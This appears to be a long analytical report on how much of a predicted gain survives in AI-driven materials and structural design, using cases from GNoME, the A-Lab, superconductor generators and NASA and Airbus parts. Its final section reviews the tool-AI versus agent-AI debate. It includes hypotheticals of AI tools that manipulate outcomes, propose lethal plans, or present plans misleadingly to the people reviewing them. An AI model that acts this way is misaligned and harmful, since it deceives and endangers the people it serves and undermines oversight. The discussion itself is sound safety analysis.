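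Laboratory results partly support the classifier's predictions for unfamiliar compounds. It gave 14 of the 34 Florida targets a disorder probability above 50 percent. Di Gianluca and colleagues could not confirm the predicted structure in any of the 14, and nine appeared to form a disordered version, although X-ray results were inconclusive for three of the nine. However, Jakob and colleagues counted 23 A-Lab products with known disordered versions, and the classifier flagged only 16 of them.

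A yes-or-no label also leaves out how ordered a material is, as Peng and Zhong (2026) stress in *Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials*. For an alloy with two kinds of site, they measure order by taking the fraction of each kind that one element fills and subtracting one fraction from the other. If the element fills 85 percent of one kind and 15 percent of the other, the order parameter is 0.7, where 1 means perfect order and 0 means random mixing. YAl₃Cu₂, one of the eight compounds that formed in the Florida trial, had an order parameter of 0.7.

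A material that turns out to be disordered may still be useful. Jakob and colleagues note that the ordered crystal can give a rough estimate of the real material's properties, and that disordered lithium oxides are promising battery cathodes. The share of useless predictions could therefore be much smaller than these rates, which describe how often the predicted structure would fail to form.

### Ten entries checked by hand

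Two experimental chemists, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), had already examined GNoME without a classifier. In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, they picked ten of GNoME's 384,870 stable structures at random, searched the ICSD for related crystals, and found a known structure type for every one. The known crystal usually had higher symmetry, because GNoME had put similar metals on separate sites.

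The check of Hf₄Ir₈N₄NbZr₁₁ illustrates the method. Hafnium and zirconium are among the most similar pairs of elements in the periodic table and almost certainly mix, and niobium probably mixes with them too. Treating all three as one metal, M, turns the formula into M₁₆Ir₈N₄, or M₄Ir₂N. The predicted compound has the same structure as Zr₄Ir₂N, which chemists already knew.

All ten compounds had a known structure type, which is strong evidence for such a small sample that most of GNoME's entries do. If only 74 percent of the entries had one, ten random picks would all have one about 5 percent of the time. However, a known structure type doesn't prove disorder. The classifier flagged nine of the ten as probably disordered, all except Ac₄P₈S₂₈Tl₈. Cheetham and Seshadri matched that compound to a known one by replacing actinium with lanthanum and thallium with rubidium. The match doesn't require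 any elements to share a site, so the classifier may be right not to flag it.

Cheetham and Seshadri also compared the symmetry of all 384,870 structures with that of measured crystals. About 10 percent of GNoME's structures have no symmetry beyond the repetition of the unit cell, compared with less than 1 percent of those in the ICSD. The most common symmetry type among measured crystals accounts for about 8 percent of them but only 1.6 percent of GNoME's structures. Artificial order would produce this pattern, because equivalent sites stop being equivalent once they hold different elements. The comparison can't be used to count the disordered entries, however, because some real crystals also lose symmetry when they cool.

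This kind of error can greatly inflate the number of apparent discoveries. The fifteen lanthanides are very similar metals, and there are 455 ways to choose three of them. If any lanthanide can occupy a certain site in a known crystal, software that models only ordered structures can list hundreds of supposedly new compounds that a chemist would consider mixtures based on one structure.

The database also contains 41,667 compounds, 11 percent of the total, that include highly radioactive or very scarce elements such as actinium and technetium. The physics behind these predictions may be correct, but the search did not require that people be able to obtain and handle the ingredients.

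### Searching for known disordered relatives

Yamazaki, Huang and colleagues (2026) present a more systematic method in *Navigating Order-(Dis)order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions*. It checks whether anyone has already recorded a disordered version of a predicted crystal. They call the recorded crystal a disordered parent and the predicted one its ordered child. The search has four steps.

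1. Choose two or more elements in the predicted crystal and treat them as the same element.
2. Work out the symmetry again. It rises if only the difference between those elements had lowered it.
3. Write a label that gives the new symmetry, the occupied sites and the elements that share them.
4. Look for a measured crystal with the same label, and repeat the process for every other combination of elements.

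Treating magnesium and nickel as one element in the A-Lab's Mg₃NiO₄ makes all the metal sites equivalent. The label then describes a simple cubic oxide in which the two metals share sites, and the ICSD contains such crystals.

Yamazaki and colleagues tested the method on 35 compounds that the A-Lab had reported making. It found disordered parents for 21 of them, or 60 percent. Leeman and colleagues had suspected three of these parents but not identified them in their critique of the A-Lab. In a sample of 50,000 stable GNoME structures, the method found parents for only 367, or 0.73 percent.

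| Check | What it counts | ICSD | Materials Project | GNoME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Compounds with substitutional disorder | 35% (measured) | 39–47% | 80–84% |
| Inspection by hand | Structures of a known type, usually with artificial order | Not checked | Not checked | 10 of 10 |
| Family trees | Ordered structures with a recorded disordered parent | 6.1% | 23.3% (crystals with up to 20 atoms per cell) | 0.73% |

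GNoME has the highest rate in the classifier's row and the lowest in the family-tree row because the two methods count different things. The classifier estimates whether a compound would be disordered if made. The family-tree method counts a compound only if somebody has already made and recorded a disordered version with the same elements. For example, Hf₄Ir₈N₄NbZr₁₁ counts as a match in the check by hand because Zr₄Ir₂N has the same structure, but the family-tree method finds a parent for it only if the ICSD lists a crystal in which hafnium, zirconium and niobium share the zirconium sites.

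Few chemists have explored the combinations of elements that GNoME tends to predict. Yamazaki and colleagues therefore describe their figure as a lower bound, mainly because records are missing. If 80 percent of GNoME's compounds would be disordered, the method finds a recorded parent for about one in 110 of them. The A-Lab's targets came from much better-studied chemistry, so more of their parents were on record.

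The method also shows why a more accurate energy calculation doesn't solve the problem. Yamazaki and colleagues took structures from two generative models, selected those with no internal symmetry and a known disordered parent, and recomputed them with DFT. Between 80 and 90 percent of these structures lay within 0.1 eV per atom of the hull, so a typical energy filter would have kept them.

Among ten generative models trained on the same data, the share of structures with known disordered parents ranged from 3.4 to 14.2 percent. Models that build symmetry into the design tended to have the lowest shares. They may generate fewer artificially ordered crystals, but a model's share could also be low because it generates chemistry that nobody has studied.

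### Steering a generator towards order

Once a classifier can estimate disorder, a search can take the estimate into account. Valentini and colleagues did this with their superconductor generator, which turns random noise into a crystal in many small steps. At each step, the network makes a prediction without any target and one for each target, and the program combines them:

ε = ε₀ + w_d (ε_d − ε₀) + w_T (ε_T − ε₀)

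Here ε₀ is the prediction without a target, ε_d is the prediction for an ordered crystal and ε_T is the prediction for a high critical temperature. A weight of zero removes a target's effect, and a weight of 2 doubles it. Valentini and colleagues generated 5,000 structures aimed at order and 5,000 aimed at both order and high critical temperature. Together with the runs that had no target or critical temperature alone, these make a controlled comparison.

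| Target | Median predicted critical temperature (K) | Predicted to be ordered | Ordered and above 5 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 18.2% | 2.4% |
| High critical temperature | 8.5 | 9.8% | 4.9% |
| Order | 1.0 | 68.2% | 7.8% |
| Both | 4.1 | 56.5% | 18.1% |

Steering towards order alone produced more ordered superconductors above 5 K than steering towards critical temperature did, so disorder was the greater obstacle to finding them. With both targets, the share of these superconductors was 7.5 times as high as without steering. These comparisons leave out duplicates and failed structures, which were more common with steering. Measured against all 5,000 structures, the improvement was about sixfold.

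The gain shrank further when Valentini and colleagues tested more structures for stability. They generated 100,000 structures with both targets and 100,000 with none. For a baseline without a generative model, they made 101,595 structures by replacing metals in known crystals with their neighbours in the periodic table. They applied the same filters to all three groups for order, novelty, energy, metallic behaviour and stable vibrations.

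| Result | Both targets | No target | Element substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable candidates predicted to superconduct above 5 K | 32 | 20 | 34 |
| Their share of all stable candidates | 11.2% | 4.7% | 3.9% |
| Number without hydrogen or technetium | 13 | 9 | 30 |
| Number suitable for arc melting | 8 | 7 | 15 |

Steering halved the share of new candidates within 0.05 eV per atom of the hull, from 12.6 to 6.3 percent. The training data help to explain the drop, because they included few stable examples. Of the 7,183 superconductors, 290 were predicted to be ordered and had critical temperatures above 5 K, and only 21 of those lay on or below the hull. Also, neither target rewarded stability.

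The difference between 32 candidates and 20 is also weak evidence that steering helped. If both methods were equally productive, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in eight. Element substitution found slightly more promising candidates than the steered generator overall, and did much better once compounds with hydrogen or technetium were removed, because it supplied about three times as many new structures to the later filters. The steered generator needed fewer calculations per promising candidate.

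The same classifier labelled the training data, steered the generator and filtered its output. Valentini and colleagues acknowledge that steering may favour compositions that the classifier gets wrong. This would be the optimizer's curse affecting the correction itself. They also suspect that the generator produced so many compounds of hydrogen and technetium because the model that predicts critical temperature scores them highly. They propose checking the predictions independently by comparing the energies of ordered and disordered arrangements, or by making the compounds.

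### Vibrations that break a crystal apart

A crystal below the hull can still be dynamically unstable, and researchers test for this by computing how it vibrates. The square of each vibration's frequency is proportional to the stiffness of the force that pulls displaced atoms back. If the force pushes the atoms farther away instead, the stiffness is negative and the frequency is an imaginary number, which programs usually print as a negative frequency.

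*PhononBench* (Han, Gao and colleagues, 2025) ran this test on 133,838 structures from seven generative models, using a fast machine-learned potential. Only 32 percent were stable. MatterGen did best among the models trained on the same standard dataset, at 45 percent, and a version of it trained on a larger dataset reached 58 percent.

The result depends heavily on how strict the test is. Numerical errors can produce slightly negative frequencies in a stable crystal, so Han and colleagues ignored negative frequencies above −0.1 terahertz (THz). The share of structures that passed rose from 19 percent with a cutoff of −0.001 THz to 64 percent with a cutoff of −1 THz.

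Most of these structures had not been through an energy filter, so the failure rate doesn't apply directly to a finished list of candidates. In the superconductor study, most of the structures that passed the energy and metal filters also had stable vibrations, even under the strictest cutoff. Checking vibrations would therefore probably rule out a much smaller share of predictions that have already passed a hull test.

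The Florida trial offers similar evidence. For eight of the 34 targets, every structure below the hull had unstable vibrations, and none of the eight formed. But most of the 34 targets failed, so eight chosen at random would all have failed about 9 percent of the time. The vibration test also can't always identify which structure will form. For YCoSi, both the predicted structure and the one that formed had stable vibrations.

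### What temperature adds and removes

Vibrations also change which compounds are stable as the temperature rises. *Universal Thermodynamic Interatomic Potentials for Crystalline Materials* (2026) notes that vibrations can shift the boundaries between phases by as much as the arrangement of the atoms does. Accounting for temperature can also show that a compound rejected by a search is stable, as with CrPS₄. In *Inverse design of superconductors and semiconductors with differentiable foundation models* (2026), ten of 45 designs could be usefully compared with competing solids at higher temperatures. One of them, V₂H₂N, lies 0.051 eV per atom above the static hull but becomes more stable than its competitors somewhere between 625 and 650 K.

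*Rapid estimation of synthesizability windows of inorganic materials from first principles* measures how well such corrections work. It calculates the temperatures and gas pressures at which vanadium oxides, tantalum nitrides, tin sulfides and copper phosphides are stable. The calculation found stable conditions for 21 compounds, 19 of which chemists have made. It correctly included Cu₃P, which lies 0.027 eV per atom above the zero-temperature hull. But it missed 16 compounds that chemists have made, 12 of them vanadium oxides. Many of these may be unstable compounds that form because the reaction never reaches equilibrium.

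Adding temperature also does not correct the error in the underlying energies. Even after a correction fitted to experiments, the computed formation energies differed from measured values by 0.055 to 0.073 eV per atom on average, more than Cu₃P's distance from the hull. The calculated phase boundaries were off by 270 K on average, although errors in the measured data may account for part of this.

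### Estimating whether anyone can make a compound

Whether chemists can make a compound also depends on ingredients, reaction rates and equipment. Synthesizability models are meant to learn all of this at once from the record of what people have made, but that record contains few confirmed failures. *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* (2025) trained its model on 49,318 compositions labelled synthesizable and 129,306 labelled unsynthesizable. The labels came from the Materials Project, which flags structures that are only theoretical. These flags can be wrong. Di Gianluca and colleagues found that the Materials Project listed YSnCu as theoretical although chemists had already reported it.

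*Synthesizability Prediction of Crystalline Structures with Structure-Aware Feature Learning and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) treats synthesizability prediction as positive-unlabeled learning, in which compounds that people have made are positive examples and all others count as unknown. The resulting score measures how much a candidate resembles known compounds and isn't a calibrated probability of successful synthesis.

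Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied two such models to GNoME in *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery*. One scores a crystal's symmetry and the sites its elements occupy, and the other scores the full structure. Of the 554,054 structures, 347,833 passed the full-structure model, but only 92,310 (17 percent) passed both.

Seventeen GNoME structures matched compounds that chemists had made, and 11 of these passed both models. If the models pass 65 percent of synthesizable compounds and no others, about 26 percent of GNoME would be synthesizable. Any false passes would lower that figure. With only 17 cases, the true pass rate for synthesizable compounds could be as low as 38 percent, which would raise the upper limit on GNoME's synthesizable share to about 43 percent. The 65 percent rate could also be too high, because Xin and colleagues had tuned the full-structure model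 on crystals added to the ICSD between 2022 and 2024, which may have included some of the 17.

Neither model can handle substitutional disorder. Of the four-element structures that passed both, 81 percent contain at least three metals, compared with 23 percent of the four-element crystals that people have made. In 39,067 of the structures that passed, or 42 percent of the whole shortlist, at least two of those metals have atomic radii within 15 percent of each other, a traditional sign that they may mix.

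## How much of the predicted gain remains after correction

The fraction of a predicted gain that is real can be close to one or below zero. It depends on the baseline, on whether engineers test the original design or search again, and on what they count as a success.

### Three measures

The retained share has two versions. The original-design share uses the real gain of the design chosen with the uncorrected model, and the new-search share uses the real gain of the best design found with the corrected model.

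The two can differ greatly. The compression-resistant block by Christensen and colleagues buckled at 0.41 of the predicted point once they analysed its actual lattice. The block they found after adding the missing kind of buckling reached 0.93 of that same prediction. (These are fractions of the whole predicted value, because no baseline enters the calculation.)

Chemists use the hit rate, the share of tested candidates that succeed, because a predicted crystal either forms or doesn't. It doesn't measure how useful each success is, and it needs to be compared with how often chemists succeed without the software.

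### The solar panels

A new-search share can be calculated from the solar study by Brenner and colleagues. A flat panel yields 1,012.3 mWh a day. The floating panels from the first search scored about four times as high, which would be about 4,049 mWh. The best corrected design, the south-facing cavity, yields 2,330.5 mWh.

new-search share = (2,330.5 − 1,012.3) / (4,049 − 1,012.3) = 0.43

With the open cube as the baseline, at 2,265.3 mWh, the result is very different:

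new-search share = (2,330.5 − 2,265.3) / (4,049 − 2,265.3) = 0.04

A reader needs the first figure to choose between flat panels and a folded structure, and the second to judge whether the search improved on human design.

Both figures are rough because they depend on the approximate factor of "about four times". If the true factor was between 3.5 and 4.5, the share is between 0.37 and 0.52 against the flat panel and between 0.03 and 0.05 against the cube. The floating design and the cavity may also have different panel areas. Brenner and colleagues describe a general cap of 800 square metres, twice the area of the base, but their later searches allowed three, five and twenty times the base area. The cavity comes from the search that allowed five times. If the floating design used less panel area, the comparison unfairly favours the cavity. The high table, the best design from the search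 that allowed three times the base area, has a share of 0.33 against the flat panel and −0.14 against the cube.

Much of the missing gain was physically unattainable. The direct sunlight that crosses the box limits any structure to about 2.6 times the flat panel's yield, so even a perfect design would keep only about 0.52 of the predicted gain over the flat panel.

These shares also depend on the assumption that the corrected simulator is accurate. When Bernardi and colleagues measured the open cube outdoors, its gain over a flat panel was about two thirds of what the simulation predicted. If the cavity's gain shrank in the same proportion, its share against the flat panel would fall from 0.43 to about 0.29. That estimate applies to a clear June day, and cloud or a lower sun could raise it. The original-design share is unknown because panels that float can't be built.

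### The superconductors

In the trial by Prakash and colleagues, the nine samples that superconducted had measured critical temperatures between 0.28 and 0.74 times the main prediction, with a median of 0.52. The median rises to 0.88 when the prediction assumes the higher repulsion between electrons.

Both medians are inflated because they include only the nine samples found to superconduct. The other nine showed no superconductivity above 4.2 K, although some might superconduct at lower temperatures. The median for all 18 samples would be 0.50 of the main prediction if those nine had critical temperatures just below 4.2 K, and 0.14 if none of them superconducts at all.

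These fractions describe temperatures rather than gains. To estimate the gain, a chemist would compare each sample with the best known superconductor made from similar metals. Prakash and colleagues list these related superconductors, and none of the nine samples reached the top of the temperature range for its related materials.

| Target | Best known relative (K) | Measured divided by predicted | Retained share of the gain |
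|---|---|---|---|
| HfTa₄Zr | 7.7 (tantalum-zirconium alloy) | 0.53 | −0.07 |
| Re₄TaZr | 6.4 (Re₂Zr) | 0.28 | −0.09 |
| Nb₂TaZr | 11 (niobium-zirconium alloy) | 0.49 | −0.15 |
| MoTaZr₂ | 7.7 (tantalum-zirconium alloy) | 0.52 | −0.50 |
| NbTa₂Zr | 11 (niobium-zirconium alloy) | 0.58 | −0.52 |

For the other four samples, the prediction was either below the best relative or less than half a kelvin above it, so there was little or no predicted gain to retain.

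This baseline is demanding because the project aimed to find new superconductors, not to beat the best alloy of each kind. The predicted crystals also did not form, so the negative shares measure what a user would get by melting the suggested elements together, not how well the calculation would have described those crystals.

### Hit rates before and after filtering

In the trial by Di Gianluca and colleagues, 8 of 34 predicted compounds formed in some ordered structure, a hit rate of 24 percent. Among the 11 targets that passed the checks for disorder, energy and vibrations, the rate was 73 percent. If only the three entirely new materials count as successes, the checks raise the hit rate from 9 to 27 percent.

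The starting figure of 24 percent is itself an average over three lists of candidates, which the team chose in different ways.

| How the team chose the candidates | Formed |
|---|---|
| On or near a hull, from combinations of elements with no reported three-element compound | 0 of 10 |
| On the OQMD hull, from combinations with exactly one reported three-element compound | 3 of 16 |
| On the Alexandria hull, with a disorder probability below 20 percent | 5 of 8 |

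The rate depends on the mix of lists, and would have been 12 percent without the Alexandria list. The eight Alexandria candidates had already passed the disorder check, so the rise from 24 to 73 percent may understate how much the three checks would help with an unscreened database.

Another bias works in the opposite direction, because the team chose the checks after seeing which compounds had formed. Suppose someone tries 20 useless filters on the same 34 results, each keeping 11 targets at random. Each filter has about a 5 percent chance of keeping at least five of the eight successes, which would appear to raise the hit rate from 24 percent to at least 45 percent. The chance that at least one of the 20 does so is about two in three. A useless filter would almost never keep all eight, so the real checks probably help, but their hit rate on new targets is likely to be below 73 percent.

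The measured gain also depends on how success is defined. Di Gianluca and colleagues cite a trial in which Prein and colleagues made 7 of 16 targets drawn from databases, six of which chemists had already reported.

Hit rates from calculations alone are even less reliable. Prakash and colleagues found that 2.3 percent of their generator's distinct structures passed every computed test, compared with 0.017 percent in an earlier search that swapped elements in known crystals, which they describe as an improvement of about 135 times. When Valentini and colleagues later ran both methods through the same filters, the generator's hit rate per distinct new composition was three times as high, at 0.48 percent compared with 0.16 percent. The two methods were about equal per structure generated. The later filters also required structures to be ordered and have a lower energy, so the studies aren't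 exactly comparable, but changing the denominator alone removes most of the advantage.

### The material and stiffness that correction uses up

Corrections can reduce the gain that they protect. Protecting Russ's portal frame against both buckling and ductile failure raised the filled share of the region from 0.411 to 0.446. How much of the predicted material saving remains depends on the conventional frame that the design replaces. If that frame filled 0.60 of the region, the protected design would keep 0.81 of the predicted saving. It would keep 0.61 of the saving if the conventional frame filled 0.50 of the region, and 0.10 if it filled 0.45.

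A correction can also reduce stiffness while using the same material. *Optimization of the initial post-buckling response of trusses and frames* (2025) first minimized the compliance of three structures without considering buckling. It then added constraints on behavior just after buckling begins to make the structures less sensitive to small flaws. The table shows the gain over the starting design, in which every bar has the same thickness, and gives buckling loads as multiples of the load applied in the search.

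| Structure | Rise in compliance after correction | Retained share of the stiffness gain | Buckling load before correction | Buckling load after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column of hinged bars | 20% | 0.95 | 1.1 | 25.6 |
| Column of rigidly joined beams | 37% | 0.86 | 0.4 | 34.9 |
| Two struts at a right angle | 60% | 0.40 | 4.6 | 48.1 |

Before the correction, the column of rigidly joined beams would have buckled at 43 percent of the load it was meant to carry, so its predicted stiffness would have been useless.

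A simpler correction, which only required a minimum buckling load during the search, kept almost all of the gain and raised compliance by about 2 percent in each case. Under an added sideways force or twist a thousandth the size of the main load, these structures failed at loads 1 to 10 percent below their predicted buckling loads. The hinged column could still carry about six times the applied load. An ordinary safety factor would cover a 10 percent shortfall, so for these examples the constraints that give up more of the gain seem worthwhile only if the structure needs a great deal of extra protection.

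### A seat bracket and a cabin partition

Finished products should provide the best evidence of retained gains, but companies often publish a predicted saving without the test results.

General Motors' *Advanced Software Design Technology Leads GM to Lighter, More Efficient Vehicles* (2018) describes a stainless-steel seat bracket that is 40 percent lighter and 20 percent stronger than the original. If both figures are correct, the bracket has twice the strength per kilogram. According to Autodesk's *GENERAL MOTORS*, Autodesk's software produced more than 150 alternatives, and the chosen design replaced eight welded pieces with one. Autodesk sells the software, and both accounts come from companies with an interest in its success.

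Neither account includes a measured failure load or a crash result, although the bracket holds seats and seat belts in place. It is also hard to credit the optimizer with the whole gain, because the baseline was a bracket made of eight pieces. Merging them into one removes overlaps and welds, so a human designer with a metal printer might have achieved some of the same saving.

General Motors called the bracket a proof of concept. Additive Manufacturing Media's *Why GM's Electric Future Is Also an Additive Future* reports that engineers were still refining the steps between design, printing and simulation, and that mass production would depend on printing becoming cheaper and faster. The saving therefore depended on manufacturing costs that the strength calculation left out.

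Airbus worked with Autodesk on a partition between an A320's passengers and its galley. In some layouts the partition has to be strong because it also supports the fold-down seats that the cabin crew use during takeoff and landing (Airbus, 2016). Airbus Group (2016) put the weight saving at 45 percent, or 30 kg, which implies that the old partition weighed about 67 kg. Airbus had completed a first phase of tests and planned a test flight that year. Autodesk reported that the team had assembled the partition from more than 100 printed pieces. Final stress tests and a certification test were still to come.

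Four years later, *Airbus Used Generative Design Technology to Improve the A320* (Johnson, 2020) described a redesigned "Bionic Partition 2.0" that was 50 percent lighter, but Airbus was still working to introduce it. None of these accounts describes either partition in airline service. Airbus estimated that the approach could prevent up to 465,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions a year if it redesigned the entire cabin of every A320 then on order.

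A simpler cabin part got further. Materialise, which prints parts for Airbus, says its spacer panels were the first Airbus cabin parts with a "bionic" design to be fully certified. They are 15 percent lighter than conventional panels. This is also a vendor's claim, but the saving is smaller, and the panels presumably carry much less load than a wall with crew seats attached.

### NASA's brackets

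For the telescope bracket at NASA Goddard, McClelland measured vibration frequencies within 3 percent of the predictions in all three brackets tested. Even if the real frequencies were 3 percent lower than predicted, both generative designs would keep about 96 percent of their gain in frequency per kilogram over the human design. This assumes that the prediction for the human design was also accurate, since that design was only simulated.

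The brackets generally failed at loads more than 200 percent above the prediction. McClelland suggests that the predictions were too low because they were based on the highest stress at any single point in each part. In an optimized bracket, stress peaks in small areas around the bolts and is low elsewhere.

Every bracket was stronger than predicted, but the analysis ranked them wrongly. It predicted that the printed parts would be stronger than the machined one, but the machined part was significantly stronger, so an engineer choosing by predicted strength would have picked a weaker part. McClelland suggests that the machined aluminium had more reliable strength data, whereas the figures for the printed metals came from manufacturers' data sheets.

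Goddard applied the process to 20 other parts, and McClelland reports similar results from vibration tests on some of them. In *Evolved Structures*, McClelland (2024) says NASA planned to use such parts on Dragonfly, a mission to Saturn's moon Titan, and on Mars Sample Return. According to Popular Science's *NASA is using AI to help design lighter parts*, engineers had already used them in balloon observatories, space weather monitors and space telescopes. McClelland developed the process, so independent tests would be useful. Still, these brackets are good evidence that optimized parts can keep nearly all their predicted stiffness when the model covers the relevant physics.

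### An antenna in orbit

NASA's evolved antenna for Space Technology 5, a mission of three small satellites with two antennas each, went into service despite a change in its requirements. Linden, Hornby and colleagues used an evolutionary search to find bent-wire shapes that would send and receive signals over a wide range of angles. Their first design had four identical arms and met the original requirements.

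*Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas* reports that the requirements changed while engineers were testing the first antennas for flight. The satellites would now fly in a much lower orbit and needed a usable signal close to the antenna's axis, where a symmetrical four-armed antenna has almost none. The design no longer met the mission's needs because the requirements had changed, not because the simulation was wrong.

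Linden and colleagues limited the search to antennas with a single, unbranched arm, because branching shapes had been difficult to build precisely. They also changed the scoring to reward an even signal in all directions around the axis, because the satellites spin. Within a month they had a new prototype. Tests in a chamber that absorbs radio reflections confirmed that it met the new requirements, and it launched on 22 March 2006.

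Hornby, Lohn and Linden, in *Computer-Automated Evolution of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*, also protected the design against manufacturing errors. Their program randomly altered candidates to imitate such errors and used the worse score.

The mission's managers had hired a contractor to design a conventional antenna, which serves as a real baseline. On a model of the satellite, two conventional antennas achieved an efficiency of 38 percent, one of each kind achieved 80 percent, and two evolved antennas achieved 93 percent. NASA flew both kinds, so the mission's gain was probably closer to 42 percentage points than to the 55 points measured with two evolved antennas. However, the published measurements for the mixed pair used a different evolved antenna from the one that flew. Calculating how much of the predicted gain remained would also require the efficiency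 predicted by the simulator.

### Costs that the fraction leaves out

A design with a retained share of one can still be a poor investment if testing costs more than the improvement is worth. Suppose an optimized bracket is predicted to save a carmaker 2 dollars per car and costs 400,000 dollars to design and test. If the whole saving is real, the bracket pays for itself after 200,000 cars. With a retained share of 0.5, it takes 400,000 cars.

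Spacecraft projects can justify higher costs per part. McClelland puts the average cost of the James Webb Space Telescope at $1.7 million per kilogram, or $170,000 per 100 grams. Removing 100 grams late in a project would save less than that, but the figure helps explain why NASA can afford to test a bracket it will use only once.

NASA requires extra testing and inspection for printed spacecraft parts. McClelland also lists heat treatment, machining after printing, removing supports by hand and reprinting parts that fail. Many of Goddard's designs could be machined instead, which would avoid most of this extra work.

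Time savings are also proportionally smaller once testing and manufacturing are included. The human-designed bracket took two days to design, while the generative designs took half an hour of an engineer's time and about an hour of computing. If manufacturing and testing take 20 working days in both cases, the whole project shrinks from 22 days to just over 20, or by about 8 percent. For the evolved antenna, design and fabrication together took about three person-months, compared with about five for the conventional one. That is a useful saving, but much smaller than the tenfold reduction McClelland reports for the bracket.

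Making and checking new materials takes a lot of expert time. Di Gianluca and colleagues melted each sample three to five times, then identified the products by hand and again with automated software. Prakash and colleagues saved effort by starting with a ten-minute test for superconductivity. They did not X-ray seven of the samples that failed it, so nobody knows whether any of those seven formed as predicted.

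### Unpublished failures and unknown gaps

Published hit rates are probably too high because researchers and companies have more reason to report successes than failures. If the true hit rate is 24 percent, and researchers publish 90 percent of their successes but only 30 percent of their failures, the published rate will be 49 percent. Di Gianluca and colleagues ask chemists to report failed attempts as well, because those reports would improve the computed hulls and show which filters work. The same bias may affect what companies announce about their products. A company announces a lighter part when the prototype is ready, but has little reason to announce that it later dropped the part because of cost or a failed test.

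Retained shares also tend to be too high when engineers calculate them with a corrected model, because engineers can correct only the gaps they know about. In the aluminium tube example, the best tube appears to keep 0.25 of the gain predicted from column buckling alone after engineers add the buckling of a perfect wall. The share falls to 0.15 after they also allow for flaws in the wall. An engineer who stopped after the first correction would have had no sign from the model that 0.25 was too high.

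An unknown gap in the model can also hide a benefit, as the strength of NASA's brackets shows. But optimizers favour designs that the model overrates, so errors that remain after a correction are more likely to reduce the real gain than increase it.

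## Arguments about AI used only as a design tool

An engineer who uses software to design a bracket can reject the design it proposes. Since 2011, people who worry about powerful AI have argued over whether this arrangement would also keep much more capable systems safe. Their arguments have mostly been about machines that did not exist at the time, but engineers have used design software for decades, and its failures can be used to check some of the claims.

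### The case for tools

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the case for AI used only as a tool in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a group that studied how to make future AI safe. The passage appears in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*. His example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one to the driver, who is free to ignore it. A tool and an agent both first calculate which action would maximize a given parameter, based on the data they have. The tool then explains the calculation to the user, while the agent carries out the action. In most software, calculating and acting are separate steps, so programmers can leave out the second. Karnofsky argues that such a tool has no reason to trick anyone.

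Topology optimization fits the description almost exactly. P is stiffness; D consists of the region, the loads and the amount of material; and A is the layout on the screen. The checkerboards and loose fragments that these programs produced are examples of a failure that Karnofsky concedes, in which a tool, without any trickery, scores the options badly and ranks the wrong one first.

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, extends the idea from single tools to a growing collection of AI services, each doing a bounded task. Earlier studies had instead pictured advanced AI as a mind pursuing goals, an idealization that theorists first developed for human decision makers. Drexler argues that even systems with superhuman abilities could safely supply designs and plans.

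More recently, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. One part would generate theories that explain the available data, and another would answer questions by estimating probabilities across those theories. They want to use it to speed up research, check the actions that AI agents propose, and help build still more capable AI safely.

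The proposals are vague about how much of AI's value such systems could deliver. Karnofsky says a general-purpose tool could be "extraordinarily useful", for example in working out how to make agents safe. Drexler's proposal goes furthest, since its comprehensive set of services would cover nearly every task people want automated. Bengio and colleagues expect "many of the benefits", arguing that a system can generate hypotheses and design experiments without pursuing goals of its own. These are judgements, and nobody has measured the share. Engineering results support the narrower claim that design tools can be very useful for some problems. NASA's brackets kept nearly all of their predicted stiffness, but the new superconductors performed worse than known alloys.

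### Pressure to remove the person

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that agents will outcompete tool AIs in the market because people slow systems down. If a person accounts for half of the delay in a trading system, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the system's speed, while a competitor that removes the person doesn't have that limit.

The engineer is often not the bottleneck in making a physical part. At Goddard, an engineer spent half an hour on each generative bracket, and eliminating that work would shorten a 20-day project by about 0.3 percent. During the search, however, approving each of the 200 candidates in one solar run would take almost 17 hours at five minutes each, so people review the final designs and let the program choose the intermediate ones.

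Gwern also argues that agents learn better because they can choose which data to collect. Two engineering systems offer some support for this. The walking-robot program chose which gaits to try on the real machine, and the A-Lab used failed syntheses to choose its next recipes. Both systems took actions, though only inside a laboratory. Karnofsky had allowed for something like this when he suggested that a tool could have a few preset, safe ways of collecting data and gain more freedom as each one proved reliable.

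The case for tools has done less well as a forecast. *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* cites Karnofsky's claim that tools "ought to be our default picture" of how general AI would work. But by 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, the leading companies were concentrating on general-purpose agents. Tools may still be safer, but people would have to choose them deliberately.

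### Plans that nobody can check by reading

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute answered Karnofsky in 2012 in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. One of his objections concerns how the tool explains itself. If it proposes a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, people cannot confirm by reading the sequence that the protein will even fold as promised. Programmers could require plans to be understandable, but the search would then optimize what people believe, which can go wrong in other ways. Yudkowsky borrows an example from a commenter in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease and the tool replies that death is certain and near. The patient then commits suicide, which makes the prediction accurate and gets rid of the disease at no cost.

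Yudkowsky argues that a programmer could not implement the English phrase "Just make suggestions" as it stands, because someone still has to define what makes one suggestion better than another.

Engineers can partly answer this objection because they can test a design without understanding it. They can pull on a bracket until it breaks without knowing why it has a particular curve. A laboratory could likewise make the protein and measure how it folds. But finding out whether it cures cancer takes a clinical trial, and rare side effects may appear only after many people have taken it. The objection is strongest where tests are slow, dangerous or don't cover everything claimed for the design.

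Another reply to Karnofsky, *Tools versus agents*, imagines asking an AI to prevent human suffering. The AI offers two plans, one that kills everyone and one that cures all diseases and makes everyone young and immortal. A person would presumably reject the first, but real plans may not be labelled so clearly. Gwern credits Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, with the point that a summary might leave out a serious drawback or present the plan in the most attractive light.

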